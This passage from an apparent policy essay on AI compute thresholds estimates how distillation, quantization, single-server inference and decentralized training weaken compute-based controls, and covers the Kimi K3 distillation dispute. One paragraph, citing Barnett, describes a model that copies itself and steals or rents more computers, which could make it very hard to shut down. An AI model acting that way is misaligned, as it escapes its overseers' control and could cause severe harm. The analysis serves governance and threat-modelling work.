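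A more relevant case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. DeepSeek used its answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The compute column below adds a rough estimate from the rule of thumb, assuming that all the students started from base models trained on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for the 72-billion-parameter version.

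| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student used about a fifth of R1's training compute and scored within five points of R1 on MATH, but 22 points below it on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for a given GPQA score. Some of the saved training compute is used at inference instead, because the students reason at length and the original Qwen2.5 models did not.

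Two other cases cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with 6x fewer training tokens, which at equal size means about 6x less compute. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats 6x as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. OpenAI's mini models often do clearly worse on benchmarks that depend on recalling facts.

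From this evidence, Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably by less than 10x. The essay also describes a student model with the same range of abilities as a teacher a hundred times its size as unlikely.

### Whose compute the count includes

Measured savings usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT, but training both took 103%. Leaving out the teacher is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its next model will cost. But if a regulator leaves it out, a student model can stay below a threshold that its teacher exceeded.

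In the worked example, training the teacher took 10^27 FLOP. With d = 5, a student with the same capability needs 2 × 10^26. A rule might also count the teacher's compute for generating the training answers, but this would add very little. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a teacher with a trillion active parameters would need 2 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^11, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, to generate 400 billion tokens. That adds 0.4% to the student's total.

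Counting all of the teacher's own training would close the gap, but it would also put harmless models over the threshold. The student's total would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and it could never fall below 10^27 however efficient the methods became. But a small company that used a frontier model to tidy its training data would also have the whole 10^27 added to its total. Counting only a share of the teacher's training, in proportion to the student's use of the teacher, would again add almost nothing, because a popular model serves millions of people. There is no obvious figure between these extremes.

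The same question applies to the compute used to train the base model. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9, or 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute already used to train the base model. A developer who downloads the base model does only this final training, so counting only that developer's compute understates the student's total training compute by a factor of thousands.

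### Adding the saving only once

The 10x and 60x rates already include the saving from copying, so only the 3x rate needs a separate factor for it. A factor of 5 is reasonable because it is within the several-fold range and below the upper bound from Olmo 3.

| Yearly rate and copying factor | From 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, no copying | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
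| 3x, d = 5 | 7.6 months | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 10x, copying already included | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 10x, d = 5 (counts copying twice) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

Copying shortens the wait by ln d ÷ ln g years, whatever the threshold. At 3x a year and d = 5, that is about 18 months. The saving happens once, while the yearly rate compounds, so the 3x rate with copying gets below 10^26 FLOP sooner than the 10x rate does but reaches 10^25 later. Applying d to the 10x rate as well would wrongly shorten every wait by another eight months.

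A study that tries to exclude distilled models may still include some, because developers rarely disclose everything they trained on. Millidge also notes that reasoning written by AI models is now all over the internet, so a model can learn from a stronger one even if its developer never used the stronger one. When it is unclear whether a fast rate includes distillation, it is safer to leave d at 1 than to risk inflating the estimate.

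### The record of followers

Companies that trail the leaders have a strong incentive to copy them, so the length of their lag gives a rough check on the saving. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for cyber.

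These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside companies hosting open models badly.

Chinese developers, who release most of the leading open-weight models, have trailed US developers by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts the present gap at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Besides distilling the leader's models, a company that follows a few months behind can buy the same training data for much less and adopt methods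 that others have already tested.

ChinaTalk builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The arithmetic works if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, because halving a 16x gap on that scale leaves √16, or 4x. A factor of 4 agrees well with the several-fold saving that Epoch AI suggests, but the two estimates are not independent, because the institute calibrated its own partly on the DeepSeek-R1 experiments that Epoch AI also uses.

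In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these lags backward-looking gaps. They measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that the follower has now, not how much compute the follower saved. A follower could keep the lag short by using as much compute as the leader.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, shows how loosely a developer's lag is connected to its saving in compute. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and gives it a capability score of 148. Grok 4 had scored 147 in July 2025 after perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5 had scored 150 in August after perhaps 6.6 × 10^25. Moonshot was about six months behind both xAI and OpenAI, but it used 86 times less compute than xAI and 11 times less than OpenAI. Epoch AI labels both US compute figures speculative. Even if they were exact, neither ratio would isolate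 the effect of copying, because Moonshot also had six months of improvements in methods and xAI probably used more compute than it needed.

In the worked example, the lag helps show whether a threshold would still cover the first open-weight copy. Six months after the original model, the least compute needed for the capability is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the 10x rate, 1.3 × 10^26 at the 60x rate and 1.2 × 10^26 at the 3x rate with d = 5. All three exceed 10^26, so a threshold at that level would still cover the copy if the developer's own country enforced it. But the margin is small, and with the 11x ratio between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, the copy would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

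### The dispute over Kimi K3

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a particular model gained from learning from a stronger one. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a number of benchmarks, including programming. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

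Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had done this. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short time between the release of US and Chinese models. The spokesperson added that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

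The timing argument is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can add another model's answers in the last stages of training, even though a few weeks are too short to pretrain a large model on them. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The spokesperson's last point has some support. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid the use it complains of.

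The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, tool use and computer vision, among other skills. According to The Insider, Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers, mostly from the Opus models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. This fits the accusation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's writing online.

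None of this shows that Moonshot used Fable in particular, because the February exchanges came before Fable and the September claim mostly concerns Opus. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

K3 also gives no usable value for d. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot trained K3 on restricted American chips in Thailand. If so, K3's performance comes partly from additional compute and partly from copying, and nobody has published enough information to separate the two.

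### Limits of copying

Distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability, so it can't produce the first dangerous model in the worked example. Someone still has to do the 10^27 FLOP run, and a filter aimed at the largest runs will still cover it. This limit helps a ban even more, because if the ban holds and nobody trains the first model, nobody can copy the dangerous capability from it. Student models could still learn related skills from permitted models, which would save some of the work.

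Learning from a stronger model also requires access to it. A developer can withhold its best model or hide the model's reasoning, which makes copying harder for outsiders but not for the developer. Companies routinely distil their own models, and the student can even outperform the teacher. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus partly because it had learned from unreleased versions of Opus. Once an open-weight model has the capability, its developer can no longer stop others from using it as a teacher.

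A student may also match its teacher on benchmarks but fall behind on harder or less familiar work. An April 2026 White House memorandum stated that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the cyber abilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.1.

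Tests of K3 support the memorandum. UK AISI and its US counterpart asked the model to develop exploits for 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It did better than any earlier open-weight model but could not complete the hardest stages, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CFR reports that the two institutes judged K3 to be about six months behind US models on cyber, even though it came close to Fable on public benchmarks. Distillation is only one possible explanation for the gap. Moonshot may have spent less effort on cyber skills, or the teacher model may have refused dangerous requests, leaving K3 few answers to copy on those tasks.

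A factor of 5 is therefore probably too high for the worked example if the dangerous capability requires broad knowledge and judgement on unfamiliar problems. The results on MATH suggest that it could be far too low for a narrow skill that a program can check. Agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs tests over many steps, may be such a skill. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can collect a teacher's code and visible actions, check them by running the tests, and continue with its own reinforcement learning without seeing the teacher's reasoning.

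## Working out the smallest hardware that can run the model

One server with eight data-centre chips can run a model with a trillion parameters. A gaming card under $2,500 can run models that do about as well on benchmarks as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. So once somebody has trained the dangerous model in the worked example, or a smaller student with the same skill, a threshold on training compute does nothing to stop people who obtain a copy from running it. Large clusters still matter for harms that require many copies of the model or very long reasoning.

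### Why running takes so few chips

Barnett describes a gap between the thousands of chips that train a frontier model and the few that run it. The gap exists mostly because training takes far more computation. In the worked example, training takes 10^27 FLOP and each token of an answer takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP. Eight H100s at half their peak speed do about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They could do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer in half a second, but they would need 8,000 years to train the model.

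Training also takes more memory than running the model. A common training setup stores each parameter, its gradient and running averages based on past gradients, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A finished model needs two bytes per parameter or fewer.

The French company Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 is a recent example. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. The company published the weights (the parameters) on 29 October 2026. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that every example in the model's documentation runs it on eight GPUs.

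### How much memory a model needs

A chip can only run a model quickly if the parameters fit in its memory, or in the combined memory of several linked chips. The rule is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the usual precision for a newly trained model, they take up 2.1 TB. At 4 bits they need 525 GB, which fits on seven chips with 80 GB each. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they contain some extra numbers, and Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5. That brings Large 4 to 567 GB, so it needs all eight chips of a standard server, which leaves 73 GB for working memory.

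The rule matches what suppliers recommend. Mistral Large 3, the previous model, has 675 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter it takes up 675 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in an eight-chip H100 server. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends a server with the larger H200 or B200 chips at 8 bits, allows H100s or the older A100s at 4 bits, and calls for several servers at 16 bits.

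Most of the working memory holds data on the text the model has read or written so far. For each token, the model stores two lists of numbers per layer, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to produce the next one. Epoch AI assumes 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), or a little under 1 MB per token. At that rate, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would need about 16.5 GiB, and a text of a million tokens, the most that Large 4 accepts, would take more memory than the model's own 4-bit parameters. Newer designs store this data more compactly, but a small machine's memory still limits the length of text it can handle.

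### How fast it runs

To write one token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second from memory, so eight can read 26.8 TB. Gerke gives Large 4 about 49 billion active parameters, while the model's documentation, as quoted by News.at, gives 52 billion. With the higher figure, the chips read 26 GB per token at 4 bits, which limits them to about 1,000 tokens per second. If the model in the worked example uses all of its trillion parameters for each token, the limit is about 50 tokens per second. Real systems are slower, partly because the chips have to exchange results at every layer, but even 10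 tokens per second is faster than most people type.

The difference between the two models comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Large 4 consists partly of 128 specialised subnetworks and uses only four of them, plus one shared one, at each step. All 128 still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. The design therefore saves time but no memory, as a comparison of five models shows:

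| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 540 GB | 540 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 2,100 GB | 567 GB | 26 GB |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 256 GB | 69 GB | 69 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 238 GB | 64 GB | 3 GB |
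| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | 3 billion | 62 GB | 17 GB | 2 GB |

Medium 3.5 and Small 4 need almost the same amount of memory, but Small 4 can generate text about 20 times as fast on the same chip. Heise's *Mistral AI* reports that Medium 3.5 runs on four GPUs, which is consistent with the 256 GB it needs at 16 bits. At 4 bits, either model would fit on a single 80 GB chip.

Large 4 may not need AI chips. A server with ordinary processors can hold 768 GB of standard memory and read about 460 GB per second. Generating each token with Large 4 requires reading 26 GB, so the server could write at most 17 tokens per second. That is fast enough for a conversation, though the server would take a long time to read a long document. It would write less than one token per second with the model in the worked example. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size is therefore harder to contain, because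 someone without AI chips could still use it.

### How quantization works

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits by rounding it. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Suppose a block contains 0.12, −0.07, 0.35 and −0.28, and the 4-bit values are whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest number, 0.35, becomes 7, which makes the scale 0.05. The software then stores the block as 2, −1, 7 and −6, which become 0.10, −0.05, 0.35 and −0.30 when the model runs. If one number in a block is very large, the scale becomes coarse and the small numbers round to zero, so blocks usually contain only 16 to 128 parameters. The scales account for most of the difference between 0.5 and 0.54 bytes per parameter.

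Better methods account for the other parameters instead of rounding each one separately. GPTQ (Frantar et al., 2022) rounds a few parameters at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error, using sample text to estimate which errors most affect the model's output.

A developer can also train the model to work at low precision. During part of the training, the model calculates with rounded parameters while the software keeps and updates precise copies, so the model learns parameters that still work after rounding. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-20b, which runs in 16 GB of memory.

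### What quantization costs in accuracy

At 8 bits, the loss of accuracy is negligible. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format was effectively lossless, while 8-bit whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1% to 3%. Rounding only the parameters to 4 bits and keeping the calculations at 16 bits did about as well as the 8-bit formats.

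Rounding a model to four bits can reduce its performance more on long texts. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* describes the 4-bit version as similar in performance to the 8-bit one but reports a drop on texts of more than 64,000 tokens. It also reports a slight loss on images, probably because Mistral tuned the rounding mostly on text. Mistral gives no figures for either loss. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* has a similar warning about long texts for the smaller model. This could matter for a dangerous capability that involves hours of work on one problem, because the record of that work is a long text.

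Below 4 bits the losses grow quickly. Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, a Meta model from 2022, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Perplexity was 8.34 at 16 bits, 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits, but 9.58 at about 2.2 bits. With simple rounding, the model failed completely at 3 bits, with a perplexity in the thousands.

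OPT-175B is an easy case because Meta trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and measured how much their prediction error rose when they rounded the parameters after training. The results fit a formula of this form:

added error ∝ (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P ÷ c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. More training text also increases the damage, because a heavily trained model stores more information in each parameter and tolerates less rounding error. At low precision, extra training text can eventually make the rounded model worse overall.

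The model in the worked example has 170 training tokens per parameter, roughly a hundred times as many as OPT-175B, so it would probably lose more quality below 4 bits than GPTQ's figures suggest. There is less reason to worry about the formula at 4 bits, because Kumar and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the Llama 3.1 models did well at 4 bits, including one with 8 billion parameters and almost 2,000 training tokens for each. A developer can also avoid much of the damage by training the model with low precision in mind.

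Four bits is therefore a sensible assumption when estimating the smallest hardware. It is also close to the best use of limited memory. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports more than 35,000 experiments, in which a 4-bit model nearly always beat a model with the same file size but fewer parameters and higher precision.

### Smaller models

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 cuts its memory about fourfold, and after that the only way to save much more is to use fewer parameters. Distillation can help a smaller model keep the larger one's abilities, at least for narrow skills. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 360 GB at 4 bits. In May 2025, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 4.4 GB and so runs on a laptop. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in data collected by Epoch AI.

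That score doesn't show that the student has everything a dangerous capability would require. If a student a tenth the size of the model in the worked example did have the capability, it would take up 54 GB and fit on one data-centre chip. A student a hundredth of the size would fit on a phone with enough memory, but it would probably be too small for broad ability.

### When frontier performance reaches a gaming card

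In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long models that run on one consumer graphics card take to match the best models. It first worked out the largest model that fits on Nvidia's top gaming card at 4-bit precision. The RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters uses 13.6 GiB for the parameters, 6.6 for working memory and 2 for the software, or 22.2 in total. Epoch set the limit at 28 billion parameters for this card and at 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. It then fitted one line to the scores over time of the best open models below the limit and another to those of the best models of any size. Finally, it calculated the average distance between the two lines.

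| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index includes the other two tests. LM Arena is the only one based on what users prefer, and it gives the longest lag. Epoch cautions that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. Epoch also used scores from published evaluations and did not test the 4-bit versions on a card, so the lag probably doesn't account for any accuracy lost to rounding. On the other hand, people can run models larger than Epoch's limit if they accept slower answers or rougher rounding.

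Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, a small model released in July 2025, scored 53 on the index, which averages many tests. OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, scored 52. But o1 was still ahead on the other three measures, including GPQA Diamond, where it scored 75% against Qwen3's 71%.

Evidence from 2026 is weaker. Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone, so it runs easily on a gaming card. The investor Tunguz claims that it matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier. His chart relies on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Solving such problems is about the easiest kind of skill to fit into a small model, so the comparison is weak evidence of broader ability. It also doesn't show that the lag has grown to 23 months, because larger models that still fit on a gaming card may have matched GPT-4o much earlier.

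In the worked example, the wait is longer if developers keep the ratio of 170 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters then falls with the square root of training compute. To fit on an RTX 5090, the model has to shrink 25-fold, from a trillion parameters to 40 billion, so the training compute has to fall 625-fold, to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This takes 2.8 years at the middle rate of 10x a year, 19 months at 60x and almost six years at 3x.

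Epoch's lag is much shorter, partly because developers train small models on far more text per parameter, using extra training compute to get a model that takes less compute to run. The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was trained on over 2,000 tokens per parameter, if its training set was as large as that of the 72-billion version. Tuning for benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter. A reasonable range for the worked example is from about one year for a skill that resembles a benchmark to about three years for a capability that requires broad knowledge. Throughout that time, anyone with a copy of the original model can run it on one server.

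### One copy is not a workforce

A server that can run one copy of the model at conversational speed can also run several at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them. Arithmetic speed then limits the number of copies. For the model in the worked example, eight H100s at half their peak speed can produce about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 40 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. The real number would be lower, because the 40 copies would share 100 GB of working memory. Running 10,000 copies would take at least 250 such servers, or 2,000 chips. By the same calculation, the 230,000 chips that trained the model could run about a million copies.

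Long reasoning needs more hardware for the same reason. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord mentioned a system that wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. That is roughly 60 million tokens. The eight-chip server would take more than eight hours to write that much if the model could work on many parts in parallel, and two weeks if each step depended on the last. If a model becomes dangerous only after reasoning this much or far more, a stolen copy is of limited use to someone with one such server. Barnett likewise suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which governments may already monitor.

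Ord argues that when developers improve results by using more compute each time a model runs, having a copy of the parameters matters less, because most people who have one can't afford to use it fully. The first version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), stated that rapid growth in compute per run would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing the weights of closed ones. Eight months later, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) stated that it would "somewhat lower" their importance. The weaker wording seems right, because many uses of a model don't require extreme amounts of reasoning.

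The same report adds that this shift would reduce the need for power-intensive data centres. Copies of a model hardly need to communicate, so an operator can put them in many places. A government that relies on large clusters being easy to find might therefore miss 2,000 chips in 250 separate servers, even though it would notice them at a single site.

The cost of running many copies is also falling, at the rate of 5x to 10x a year that *The Price of Progress* found. Mixture-of-experts designs also lower this cost. If the model in the worked example had as few active parameters as Large 4, the arithmetic limit of each server would be about 20 times higher. A large workforce of copies needs a large cluster at first, but might not need one after two or three years of such declines.

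### Which harms need only one machine

One server is enough when the harm depends on a person getting knowledge they lack. Someone who needs expert advice for a dangerous project asks a limited number of questions and can wait for the answers, so even a slow copy of the model can provide them. Controlling large clusters therefore gives almost no protection against this kind of harm once the model is available. Factors outside the model, such as materials, equipment and practical skill, still limit the person.

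Some harms take a lot of compute once and very little afterwards. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software may take thousands of attempts, but the resulting attack is a small program that runs without the model. Searching with one machine takes longer, which gives defenders more time, but a patient attacker can wait, so limited hardware delays the harm more than it prevents it.

The damage from fraud and manipulation grows with the number of conversations. One copy of a model can deceive a few people at a time, so an operation targeting a whole country would need hundreds or thousands of copies. Limiting access to chips reduces the damage roughly in proportion. It helps less if a small model is convincing enough, because the attacker can then run many copies on cheap hardware.

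Large clusters matter most when the danger comes from replacing a large, skilled workforce. The main example is automated AI research, which requires many copies of the model working in parallel, plus compute for their experiments. Barnett warns that a model able to automate this research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. If so, the amount of hardware needed to pose this danger would also fall over time.

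A model that can copy itself and obtain its own computers does not fit this division by hardware. It could start on one machine and then steal or rent more, so the size of the first machine is a poor guide to the eventual harm. Barnett expects that such a system could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down if it could also cause a catastrophe.

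## Working out how much training small or scattered clusters can do

A cluster of 16 H100s would need about 5,000 years to train the model in the worked example. But the same cluster can usefully train an existing open-weight model further in days or weeks, so an open-weight model just short of a dangerous level is already a concern. Developers can also link many sites over the internet, though the largest public run of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute of a 2025 frontier model.

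### What one unmonitored cluster can train

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. The cluster's output is therefore

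16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day

or about 2 × 10^23 a year. The chips are rated at twice the speed for 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who can train at that precision needs roughly half the time.

| Training run | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 2,500 years |

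Memory also limits how large a model a cluster can train. A cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of memory, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, it can train a model with at most 80 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter model in the worked example needs 16 TB.

Although a run of 10^24 FLOP would take five years, a developer could reach the same capability sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls 10x a year and now stands at 10^24 FLOP. A developer who waits a year needs only 10^23 FLOP, which takes six months on the same cluster, and so finishes after 18 months instead of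 five years.

In the worked example, the compute requirement has to fall 5,000-fold before one such cluster can train the model in a year. That takes 3.7 years at the middle rate of 10x a year and 2.1 years at 60x. At 3x it takes 7.8 years, or 6.3 with a copying factor of 5. Each of these times would be longer if future methods save less compute in small runs than in large ones.

### Further training of a published model

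Anyone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to repeat its pretraining, which usually takes most of the compute. They only have to do the further training that adds or improves a particular skill.

Few developers publish how much compute each stage takes, but Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Covenant-72B*, they report pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then using 14.8 billion tokens, 1.3% as many, to turn it into a chat assistant. This second stage took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of thumb, which the 16-chip cluster could deliver in 12 days. The team reports significant gains on mathematics and other tests that untuned models usually do badly on.

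The share can be much smaller. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took about 1/5,000 of the base model's compute, an amount the cluster could deliver in a day and a half.

Both figures show how much less compute it can take to train an existing model further than to pretrain one, but the amount needed to add a dangerous capability depends on how far the model falls short and whether suitable training material exists. If an open-weight model took 10^27 FLOP to pretrain and fell just short of the dangerous level, the cluster would need one year to supply a five-thousandth of that compute and about 65 years to supply 1.3%. Once better methods cut the pretraining compute for a similar model to 10^25 FLOP, the cluster could supply the same shares in four days and eight months respectively.

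This is why Barnett counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one. It is also a reason to set a lower limit for further training than for pretraining. The draft treaty does this, limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP and pretraining to 10^24 FLOP. But a government that doesn't monitor 16-chip clusters would have trouble enforcing the lower limit, because a cluster of that size can reach it in six months.

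Further training is also easier to spread over many places, because separate machines can generate the attempts for reinforcement learning with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports a run across 24 linked sites. Nous also trained a version in the ordinary way, and the distributed version did better on a set of tests.

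### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In large training runs, each group of chips usually gets a copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each group calculates how every parameter should change, and all the groups average their results before any group starts the next step. This may happen hundreds of thousands of times, and each time the groups exchange a number for every parameter.

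Links inside a data centre run at 400 gigabits per second or more, which is fast enough for the data exchanged during training. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would require about 5,000 years of communication. The model has 671 billion parameters, so one exchange at 32 bits per parameter would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 exchanges.

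DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. Each site takes many training steps alone, typically tens to hundreds, and then compares its parameters with the ones it started from. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (parameters at site m − shared parameters at the start)

Here M is the number of sites. If a parameter starts at 0.50 and four sites move it to 0.53, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.57, the average change is 0.05. Plain averaging would set the shared value to 0.55. DiLoCo instead treats the average change as one large training step and adds momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a better model. All sites then continue training from the new value.

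The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In Epoch AI's example, that would cut 5,000 years of communication to ten, which is still too long. Developers therefore also compress what they send, for instance by sending only the largest changes at low precision and saving the rest for a later round. Lidin and colleagues made each exchange more than 146 times smaller this way. Their sites alternated 20 minutes of training with an average of 70 seconds of communication, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing.

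### What distance costs in efficiency

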